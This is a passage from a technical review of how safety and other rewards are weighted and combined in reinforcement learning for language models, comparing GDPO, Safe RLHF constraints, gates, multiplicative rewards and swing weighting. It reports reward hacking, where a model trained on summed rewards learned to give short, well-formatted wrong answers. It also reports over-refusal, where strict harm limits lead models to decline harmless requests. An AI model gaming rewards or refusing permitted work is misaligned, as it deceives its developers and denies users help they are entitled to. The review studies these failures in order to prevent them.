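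Much of this difference came from a readability reward that did not check the language. After the researchers added a large penalty for outputs that were not in Chinese, the share was 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. The judge then preferred their translations 71.5% and 74.0% of the time, respectively, over those of the original model. Standardising limited the damage from a badly designed reward, but fixing the reward removed most of the problem.

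Ichihara and colleagues also tried a fixed scale, using means and standard deviations estimated in advance from an older set of translations. This also prevented the model from exploiting readability, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. Choosing a reasonable scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating it for every prompt.

### GDPO and its successors

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed the same separate normalisation for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both and the other passes one, GRPO on the summed rewards gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response passes both, the advantages are the same. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so passing both counts for more than passing one.

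GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights, adds them, and normalises the totals over the whole batch of prompts. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% over five training runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%.

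For mathematics, the researchers combined a reward for correct answers with one for staying under a length limit. On AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. The original model had scored 29.8%, so GDPO avoided most of the accuracy loss that GRPO caused. GDPO also cut the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%.

Giving the rewards equal influence on the advantage did not give the researchers full control over what the model learned, because the length limit was much easier to satisfy than the mathematics. With a larger model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%,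 but also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A later comparison was much less favourable to GDPO. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with similar rewards and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8% | 90.4% |
| Add the rewards, then normalise | 39.0% | 96.4% |
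| Normalise each reward, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% |

The model trained with GDPO kept its answers short but got most of them wrong. Separate normalisation alone does not explain this, because a version that kept it but dropped GDPO's final batch step did about as well as the model trained on summed rewards. The batch step seems the likely cause, but Liu and colleagues found that it made training more stable. Until the cause is known, a developer using GDPO should monitor each reward separately during training.

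DVAO (dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization) multiplies each weight by the reward's standard deviation in the group, on the argument that a higher variance indicates a stronger signal. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k z_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}.$$

The standard deviations in the numerator cancel those in the standardised scores, leaving the ordinary weighted total. DVAO therefore ranks the responses within a group exactly as summed rewards do, and the most variable reward still dominates. The new denominator makes updates smaller on prompts where the rewards conflict. DVAO's gain of 3.2 points over summed rewards must come from this change in update size, not from a better balance between the rewards.

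The same is true of *CorrGRPO*, which Hu, Jing and colleagues introduced in September 2026. In their example, one of three rewards accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total. They replace the denominator with one based on correlations, so this reward no longer dominates the normalisation, but it still dominates the numerator, which they leave unchanged. In their coding experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. These results mostly concern choosing the size of each update, which is a separate problem from balancing the rewards.

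Researchers have also adapted GDPO to rewards that conflict. *GD²PO* (2026) reports improvements over earlier methods on a task that combines helpfulness with safety, where the same response can score well on one reward and poorly on another.

Even when each reward is normalised separately, good scores on other rewards can make up for a safety violation. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, points out that a rare violation gets a large negative score under GDPO but that the total can still be positive. If one response in a group of ten breaks a pass-or-fail safety rule, its standardised score on that rule is −3. With four other equally weighted rewards, the response's total is still positive if its standardised scores on them average more than 0.75.

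### Rewards that barely vary

Training is slow when the reward barely differs across a model's own responses, even if the reward is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance across the model's responses, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large.

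They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B with seven rewards. ArmoRM served as the true reward in place of human judgment, and five reward models were trained to imitate it, with varying success. The seventh reward ranked all responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with smaller differences between their scores. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imitations. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved Pythia's true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

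Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. There are only six data points, and the squeezed reward was an extreme case by design. With longer training, the imperfect reward models also stopped improving the true reward sooner, and it could fall as the model exploited their errors.

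This evidence can support two opposite policies. A developer could give less weight to rules with little spread, since the model being trained learns slowly from them anyway, or could stretch their scores so that it learns faster. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. Stretching makes sense for the squeezed version of ArmoRM, because its small differences were accurate. If the small differences are mostly judge error, stretching them makes training worse.

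*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with groups of four responses. In the version below, the model already follows rule A almost perfectly, and the remaining differences in its rule A scores are noise. Rule B separates one good response from three bad ones.

| Response | Rule A | Rule B | Sum of raw scores | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.32 |
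| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.58 |

Response 1 is far ahead on the raw scores. Standardising turns a deviation of 0.05 on rule A into 1.41, and response 2 then ranks first in the group because of noise.

*SAW* (stage-aware dynamic weighting) counters this by giving each reward a weight proportional to its coefficient of variation, recalculated for every batch. Adding it to GDPO raised tool-use accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a small model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a larger one. Adding it to GRPO raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the small model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for the larger one. These gains are small, and SAW's weights have the same weakness as entropy weights: they change when someone shifts the scores.

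He and colleagues have to shift one of their two rewards, which runs from −3 to 3. Such shifts can change the order of the rewards' coefficients of variation, although the paper states that they preserve it. For example, a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.5. Adding 3 to every score lowers the coefficient to 0.125, which puts it below an unshifted reward with a coefficient of 0.4. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead lowers a reward's weight according to how far the model has already mastered the objective.

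Summing the rewards first does not fully protect against magnified noise either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every response fails the main task. A minor reward then supplies all the variation in the total, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that variation up to the same size as in any other group, however small the coefficient the developer gave the reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a single prompt, the minimum error in the estimated training update after this division is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

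Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on this constant to handle a formatting reward that nearly every response earns. A typical value, one millionth, prevents division by zero but has almost no other effect. If a rule's scores had a standard deviation of 0.001, dividing would still multiply the differences between them by about 1,000.

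A much larger constant would help. With a constant of 0.05, a rule with a standard deviation of 0.30 has a spread of 0.86 after scaling, one with 0.05 has 0.50, and one with 0.005 has only 0.09. It is sensible to base the constant on the noise found by rating the same responses repeatedly, since differences smaller than the judge's usual error should not count as full-size differences.

### Scaling before weighting

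The developer should scale the scores first and then apply the weights. A weight applied before standardising cancels out, because doubling a reward also doubles its standard deviation. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses the right order to train a model that diagnoses unsafe behaviour by AI agents. The model receives three pass-or-fail rewards, for identifying the type of failure, the real-world harm and the source of the risk. The method normalises each reward separately, then applies weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

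If a system accepts only weights on raw scores, the developer can divide each intended weight by the rule's standard deviation. Suppose a safety rule with a standard deviation of 0.05 should have three times the influence of a style rule with 0.30. The raw weights are then 3/0.05 and 1/0.30, or about 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for style when scaled to sum to 1.

The order matters for data-derived weights too. In the example at the start of this section, applying ENCORE weights to raw scores leaves the wide rule with 2.4 times the influence of the narrow one. If the same weights were applied to standardised scores, the wide rule would have only 0.41 times the influence of the narrow one, so the penalty on entropy would take full effect. Share entropy cannot be calculated from standardised scores, because some of them are negative.

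The standard deviations should measure differences between responses to the same prompt, and those responses should come from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that separates one language model's responses well may hardly separate another's, so scales taken from an old preference dataset can be badly wrong. Estimates from a single group of responses to one prompt are also unreliable, with a relative error of about 27% for eight responses with roughly normal scores. Pooling the within-prompt variance over a batch of 512 such groups reduces the error to about 1% and avoids magnifying trivial differences on prompts where all the responses are nearly alike.

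These scales need updating as training changes the model. Ichihara and colleagues found that reward statistics differed between kinds of text, so a scale fixed in advance was unstable. But updating also changes how much a given difference counts. If a rule's standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.05 as the model improves, a difference of 0.1 on that rule counts six times as much as before. This may be welcome for a safety rule if the remaining differences are real, but harmful for any rule if they are only noise.

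Standardised scores also average zero at every step, whether or not the model is getting safer, so the developer has to keep the raw averages to see any progress. Paruolo and colleagues raise the same problem for indexes updated every year, and add that standardising may work poorly when scores are very skewed.

Scaling makes the weights mean what they appear to mean, but it is not a reason to make them equal. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights in MO-GRPO may be unsuitable when objectives differ in priority, as safety and style do, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

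## Handling rare and severe violations

Scores measure how often responses break a rule but not how much harm a violation does, even on a common scale. Suppose a rule forbids instructions for building a weapon, and one response in 1,000 breaks it. A developer can score compliance, giving 1 to the 999 responses that follow the rule and 0 to the one that breaks it, or score violations, with the ones and zeros swapped.

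| Coding | $1-E$ | Rating entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance (999 ones, one 0) | 0.00014 | 0.008 |
| Violation (999 zeros, one 1) | 1 | 0.008 |

The two columns contain the same information, but $1-E$ is about 6,900 times larger in the second because a single response accounts for the whole column total. If nine other rules each had a $1-E$ of 0.01, the entropy weight method would give the weapons rule 0.2% of the weight under the first coding and 92% under the second.

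ENCORE avoids this reversal because swapping the labels does not change how often each rating occurs, but it has a different problem. The rule's rating entropy of 0.008 gives it 99.6% of the maximum weight, which goes to rules with constant ratings. If the judge missed the one violation, the ratings would be constant and the rule would get slightly more weight.

Suppose there is also a rule against spelling mistakes, and the same response breaks both rules. The two rules then have identical scores and the same correlations with every other rule. Any formula that uses only the scores must give them equal weight, even though a spelling mistake is trivial and the other violation could get people killed.

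Graded ratings help only if a person scores violations by severity. A developer could give the weapon instructions 0 and the spelling mistake 0.9, but max–min scaling would turn both into 0 again. Standardising would turn both into −31.6, because a single exception among 1,000 otherwise equal scores always lies 31.6 standard deviations from the mean.

Preference pairs are not much help either. With one violation per 1,000 responses, only about two pairs in 1,000 contain exactly one violating response. A test of 740 pairs, the size of RewardBench's safety subsets, would contain one or two such pairs. A reward model could ignore the rule and lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

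### How good scores outweigh a violation

Suppose the weapons rule, scored as compliance, has a weight of 0.15 and the other rules share the remaining 0.85. Response A contains the weapon instructions but scores 1 on everything else, for a total of 0.85. Response B complies with the weapons rule and scores 0.8 on everything else, for a total of 0.83. A ranks higher because its lead of 0.2 on the other rules adds 0.17, while the violation subtracts only 0.15.

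A weight above 0.167 would put B ahead. The weapons rule would need more than half of the total weight to guarantee that no advantage on the other rules could make up for the violation. With ten severe rules, each would need more weight than all the ordinary rules together, which would leave the ordinary rules with less than 1/11 of the total, or about 0.09.

Such lopsided weights can harm training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) added four safety rewards together and varied the weights on three of them. Ratios of 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training noticeably unstable and lowered the final scores.

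Compensation also occurs in practice. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The failure came from adding the three rewards, none of which was faulty.

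Their remedy recalculates the weights during training, raising those of rewards that have low averages, vary a lot or have stopped improving. In mathematics, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with the adaptive weights. For a rare violation, however, the same formula would usually lower the weight when it should raise it. A rule that 999 responses in 1,000 follow has an average of 0.999 and a small standard deviation, so it looks like a reward that the model has already mastered.

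### Weights as trade-offs between stated ranges

Decision analysts, who help people make choices with several objectives, have long held that weights must come from judgment. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to compensate for doing less well on another. A weight expresses such a trade-off, so it has no meaning until someone states the amounts involved.

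"Is safety more important than politeness?" is therefore a poor question, because the answer depends on the range of violations being compared. A slightly incomplete warning may matter less than sustained abuse, and weapon instructions matter far more than either. Baron (2000) recounts in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that Keeney, in an earlier book, called ignoring the range "the most common critical mistake".

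In swing weighting, people judge how important each rule is over its range, from its worst level to its best. The developer describes these two levels for each rule and asks a person to imagine a response at the worst level on all of them. The person picks the rule they would most want to move to its best level and gives that change, or swing, 100 points. They then rate the other swings against it.

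| Swing from worst to best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Working weapon instructions → none | 100 | 0.826 |
| Someone's home address → no personal data | 20 | 0.165 |
| Rude → courteous | 1 | 0.008 |

If the worst level for privacy were only revealing someone's first name, that swing might be worth 2 points instead of 20, and privacy's weight would fall to 0.019. The person can also judge a swing that no response in the data contains, such as one to weapon instructions, but a weight calculated from the scores can't reflect it.

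Swing weights apply to scores that run from 0 at the stated worst level to 1 at the stated best. Standardising those scores first would change what the weights mean, because it divides each score by its standard deviation. This would multiply the effect of the weapons rule, whose standard deviation is 0.032, by about 32, but would multiply the effect of a courtesy rule with a standard deviation of 0.2 by only 5. Without standardisation, the weapons rule has little influence on the average ranking, but this is not a flaw, because responses seldom break the rule.

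Experiments support the analysts' worry about ranges. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports that people who rated importance directly did not adjust their weights when the range changed. Baron describes one of these experiments, by Fischer, in which people weighed a job's holidays against its salary. Widening the holiday range from 10 days to 20 did not raise the weight people gave to holidays, so each day became worth half as much salary. Swing weights came closer to doubling, which is the correct adjustment.

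But judgments are unstable even when the question is precise. Baron cites a survey in which people would pay only 20% more for a device that cut the risk of road injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In one of Baron's own experiments, people would pay about $16 to save an hour's travel when buying a $90 CD player, but about $29 to save the same hour when buying a $270 television.

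Such results strengthen the usual case for objective weights. Mukhametzyanov calls the consistency of expert opinions an important problem for subjective methods, and an index of countries may have no single decision-maker whose values should count. With calculated weights, analysts who apply the same formula to the same scores at least get the same answer. Mukhametzyanov still recommends including experts' opinions.

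The case for objective weights is weak for severe violations. A company that trains a language model has a decision-maker who can set the weights, and writing a safety policy already involves judging which harms are worst. Experts may disagree about whether weapon instructions are 50 or 500 times as bad as rudeness, but they agree that the instructions are far worse, which cannot be inferred from binary violation labels alone.

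Inconsistent answers can also be partly repaired. Baron quotes the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, who advise showing people their contradictions and repeating the questions. They observe that people usually feel less sure of some answers than others and can revise those without giving up a firm view. When Baron and colleagues studied health judgments, participants raised no serious objections to such checks, and different ways of asking were more likely to produce consistent answers afterwards.

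Even with well-chosen weights, a weighted sum lets high enough scores on some criteria offset a low score on any other. Developers who don't want severe violations to be offset this way have to combine the scores differently.

### Limits on average harm

One approach is to set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings, where $C$ is positive for harmful responses.

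They wanted the most helpful language model whose every response had a cost of zero or less. Guaranteeing this for all possible responses was too difficult, so they limited the average instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. Training solves this as

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathrm{E}[R] + \lambda\big(\mathrm{E}[C] + d\big)\Big],$$

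where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, in effect the weight on harm. The multiplier rises while average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any moment the model is still maximising a weighted sum, but the weight follows from a limit that a person chose and not from the spread of the scores.

This constrained objective has become a common starting point, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it standard. That paper also caps the multiplier. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, it works like any fixed weight, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh the harm again.

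A limit on average cost also lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. In their experiments, the researchers started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

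Their solution replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging. The two responses then have an average of 2.5, and the very safe one no longer offsets the unsafe one. Training with this penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses. But the average of $\max(C, 0)$ can never be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the cost model wrongly flags even a few harmless responses, the pressure to avoid them keeps growing.

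Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed $\lambda$. They subtract the penalty $\lambda\max(\mathrm{E}[C]-d,\,0)$, where $d$ is now the highest average cost they allow. According to their theorem, the best solution exceeds this limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. If rewards can be negative, $\lambda$ needs to be twice as large. For non-negative rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 100, but in practice they use a moderate value.

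This method averages costs across responses before taking the maximum, so low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones. For example, nine harmless responses with a cost of 0 and one harmful response with a cost of 1 exactly meet a limit of 0.1. Pandit and colleagues chose this approach because they expected that limiting the cost of each response would make training brittle.

Rare violations are hard to control with any of these methods. If one response in 1,000 breaks a rule, about 60% of training batches of 512 responses contain no violation, so the multiplier changes largely by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the plain average with a limit that the model must meet with high confidence. For a pass-or-fail rule, it takes about 3,000 responses without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate is below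 1 in 1,000.

A single cost model also merges all harms. In Dai and colleagues' data, a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, so one multiplier has to cover both mild and severe categories. Mathematically, a developer could instead set a separate limit for each category, with a far lower one for weapons than for rudeness.

The main drawback of a strict limit is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Refusing everything satisfies any limit on harm, so only the helpfulness reward discourages refusal. Suppose that answering a borderline question adds 2 to the reward and 0.5 to the expected harm, compared with refusing. Once the multiplier on harm exceeds 4, refusing scores higher.

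Errors in the cost model make this worse. Pandit and colleagues report an example in which a response told a novelist to call a locksmith because nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response 0.80, well into the unsafe range. They attribute the high score to the model's sensitivity to keywords and its training on comparisons, which makes one of two harmless responses look harmful relative to the other. Their own model, trained on labels of "safe" and "unsafe", scored the same response 0.05.

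Developers can also apply a limit after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost while the model writes a response. This makes the limit easier to change, but the cost model's mistakes still affect the responses.

### Worst scores, gates and products

A stricter approach lets one failure cancel everything else. The simplest version scores each response by its worst rule:

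$$S_i = \min_k x_{ik}.$$

Response A now gets 0 and response B gets 0.8. But a response that scores 0.5 on one rule and 1 on the other nine ties with a response that scores 0.5 on all ten, so a model gets no training signal from improving on any rule except the one where it scores lowest.

Taking the minimum also tends to select ratings that are too low because of judge error, so adding rules tends to lower the score of an unchanged response. Suppose a response deserves 0.7 on every rule and the judge's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of ten ratings then averages about 0.55, and the lowest of fifty about 0.48.

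A gate keeps the weighted sum for responses that pass the severe rules and gives the rest zero. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward $r(y)$ by the pass-or-fail scores on a set $H$ of hard constraints:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y)\prod_{k \in H} s_k(y).$$

If any constraint scores 0, the product is 0. The rules in the gate need no weights, so the developer only has to decide which rules belong there.

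In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on questions about images. They use a gate because a plain sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". They divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and the reward is zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them.

Their gate can be harsher than it looks because they stretch the scores within each group of responses before applying it. Suppose a response scores 0.6 on one essential criterion and 1 on the rest, and the group's scores on that criterion range from 0.4 to 1. The gate allows one partial pass, so the original scores would earn a reward. But the printed formulas stretch that range to run from 0 to 1, which turns the 0.6 into 0.33. With the pass mark at 0.5, this closes the gate. A developer who combines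 a gate with rescaling should apply the gate to the original scores.

Gates can also apply to groups of criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a dimension of a medical answer counts only if the answer meets all of that dimension's criteria and does not trigger a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. However, rewards from the dimensions are still added together, so an answer that delays urgent care can earn reward from the others.

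OpenAI uses a smoother version. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward that the company introduced with GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A response with a severe violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A response with a minor violation gets an intermediate safety score, and helpfulness can still compensate for it. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

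In this scheme, written policy determines severity. For illicit behaviour, the policy prohibits responses that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so it permits a general overview of how car thieves work but not detailed instructions. OpenAI's earlier training focused on whether the request sounded malicious. One older model, o3, gave full details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when asked in technical language, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

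Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores discourages empty refusals, because an unhelpful response gets a low reward even if it is perfectly safe. The helpfulness score is also higher for refusals that explain why and offer safe alternatives. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts, the new training made responses safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones.

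All of these rules depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, because a perfect response that the judge wrongly flags looks exactly like response A. If each of ten gates wrongly closes on 1% of good responses, independently of the others, about 10% of good responses get zero. With fifty gates, 39% do. In a weighted sum, a false alarm on a rule with a weight of 0.02 would lower the score by only 0.02.

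False alarms are a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant responses. If one response in 1,000 is a violation, only about 9% of the flagged responses are real violations. The rest are compliant, and a model in training will learn to avoid whatever they have in common. A gate therefore needs a judge whose false alarm rate is low compared with the rate of real violations, or a second check on every flagged response.

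The same applies to systems that filter finished responses. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets separate thresholds for two harmfulness scores and a measure of the model's uncertainty. It withholds the response if any of the three exceeds its threshold, so one badly calibrated score can make it withhold many good answers.

Some developers add a separate reward for answering harmless requests. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a sensitive prompt earns 0.5 for safety and 1.0 for not refusing, while a refusal earns only the 0.5. Because the two rewards are added, one can again compensate for the other. As the formula stands, an unsafe answer to a sensitive prompt would lose the 0.5 but keep the 1.0, so it would score higher than a safe refusal.

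### Putting safety first in an ordering

Priority ordering compares responses on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. It requires an order of importance but no weights.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) applies this to preference pairs as a simple baseline. If both responses are harmless, the more helpful one is preferred. Otherwise, the more harmless one is preferred. The resulting preference pairs work with standard training methods.

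The ordering works well with pass-or-fail labels but badly with finely graded scores, which almost never tie. A response with a safety score of 0.981 would rank above one with 0.980 even if it were useless and the difference were only noise.

Treating small differences as ties creates a new problem. Suppose differences of less than 0.05 in safety count as ties.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
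|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.98 | 0.3 |

P ties with Q on safety and wins on helpfulness, and Q beats R in the same way. But R beats P on safety, because their scores differ by 0.08, which is too much to count as a tie. No ranking or single reward can reproduce this cycle. A fixed threshold, such as counting every score above 0.9 as safe, avoids the cycle, but then a response at 0.89 loses to every response above 0.9.

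### Penalties that steepen near failure

Developers can also keep a sum but transform the scores so that very low ones cost more. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take the idea from economics, where the first loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than the tenth. With the settings they chose, a reward $r$ with an acceptable minimum of $\tau$ becomes

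$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau, \\ 2(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau. \end{cases}$$

Each additional point above the minimum adds less to the score, while each point below it counts double. Suppose the minimum, $\tau$, is 0, and one response scores −3 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, while another scores 0.5 on both. Both responses total 1. Transforming only the harmlessness scores changes the totals to −2 and 0.91.

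The researchers trained Gemma 2B this way and compared it with a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred the new model's responses in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. When the researchers removed the double penalty but kept the logarithm, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model began to evade questions. The shape of the curve can therefore affect over-refusal as much as its strictness does.

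Doubling the penalty does not rule out compensation, because six more points of helpfulness would still offset a harmlessness score of −3. Using a logarithm all the way down to zero is stricter. Adding weighted logarithms ranks responses in the same order as raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so a score of zero can never be outweighed. With the earlier weights of 0.15 and 0.85, a response that scores 1 on all the ordinary rules loses to response B if its score on the weapons rule is below about 0.28.

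The weighted logarithm is sensitive to small errors in scores near zero. Moving the weapons score from 0.01 to 0.02 changes it by 0.10, but moving the score from 0.91 to 0.92 changes it by only 0.0016. Few judges can reliably tell 0.01 from 0.02. Setting a floor, such as 0.05, limits this noise, but it also limits the penalty, so a large enough advantage on other criteria may again outweigh a violation.

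### Reward models that read the safety policy

Severity also depends on where a model is used. A violent scene may be acceptable for a film studio but break a children's publisher's rules. A bank may forbid financial advice that a general assistant could give. A reward model with a fixed definition of safety needs new training data whenever the policy changes.

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model that takes as input the conversation, the response and a policy, which the developer supplies as a list of written categories. The model returns a label and a safety score from 0 to 1. During training, a response counted as unsafe if it violated any category on the list, so adding or removing a category could change the response's label.

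To teach the model degrees of severity, the researchers had a language model divide each category into types of violation and order them from worst to mildest. The language model then wrote guidelines of increasing strictness, with the laxest banning only the worst type. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they were confident that the stricter one caught more than 95% of what the laxer one caught. Training was meant to make the model give the same response a lower safety score under the stricter guideline. (The printed loss function has the two guidelines reversed.) The researchers checked 100 of the retained pairs by hand and found that 85% had the intended order.

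On CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar policies, the model reached an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for the next best. F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On DynaBench, which has longer and more varied policies, the model's lead was much smaller. It scored 75.8%, compared with 73.4% for the Llama model the researchers started from.

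The model does not follow the policy completely. When the policy included a category, the model labelled 84% of the responses that violated it as unsafe. Deleting the category lowered this only to 72%, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it to about 14%. A developer who wants to allow something should therefore permit it explicitly in the policy rather than just remove the ban.

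Jiang and colleagues also used the model to train Mistral-7B, multiplying its safety score by a helpfulness score, as OpenAI does. The table shows their results for one of the two training methods they tried, averaged over five policies.

| Source of the safety score | Safety (0 to 1) | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
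| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model had the best combined score, but training with the original Llama model produced safer responses under all five policies. The original model's combined score was lower because the responses were less helpful, which the researchers attribute to excessive caution. Whether the caution is excessive depends on the harm. More helpful responses are probably worth more violations of a film studio's rules on swearing, but they would not be worth more responses that give weapon instructions. The combined score counts both kinds of violation equally.

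## Choosing a set of weights and testing it

A developer makes the most consequential decisions about a safety reward before calculating any weights. The steps work best in this order:

1. Set hard limits on violations that nothing else should offset, and take those rules out of the weighted sum.
2. State how much each remaining rule matters over a described range of violations.
3. Put the scores on a common scale. For stated priorities, the scale runs from the described worst level to the best. For weights calculated from data, it is the standard deviation.
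4. Rate some responses repeatedly, then reword or drop rules whose ratings are mostly noise.
5. Choose a weighting rule.
6. Test the weights, first on preference pairs and then by training a model with them.

Checking reliability before setting the limits would be risky, because a filter for noisy ratings could discard a severe rule. For this reason, the filter in *RAR^2* keeps any rule that a domain's policy protects, no matter how unstable its ratings are.

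The choice in step 5 depends mainly on the available data.

| Weights | Data needed for ten rules |
|---|---|
| Equal | None |
| Stated importance | Answers from people or a model, such as 45 comparisons between rules |
| ENCORE | Many ratings on each rule, but no preference labels |
| Fitted | At least a few hundred labelled preference pairs |
| Gating network | Usually thousands of labelled pairs, covering every kind of prompt |

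### Equal weights

Equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of predicting an outcome from several measurements, such as a student's later grades from test scores and earlier grades. The table shows the correlation between each prediction and the outcome. The random weights were all positive, and the regression weights were tested on cases that were not used to fit them.

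| Outcome | People | Measurements | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
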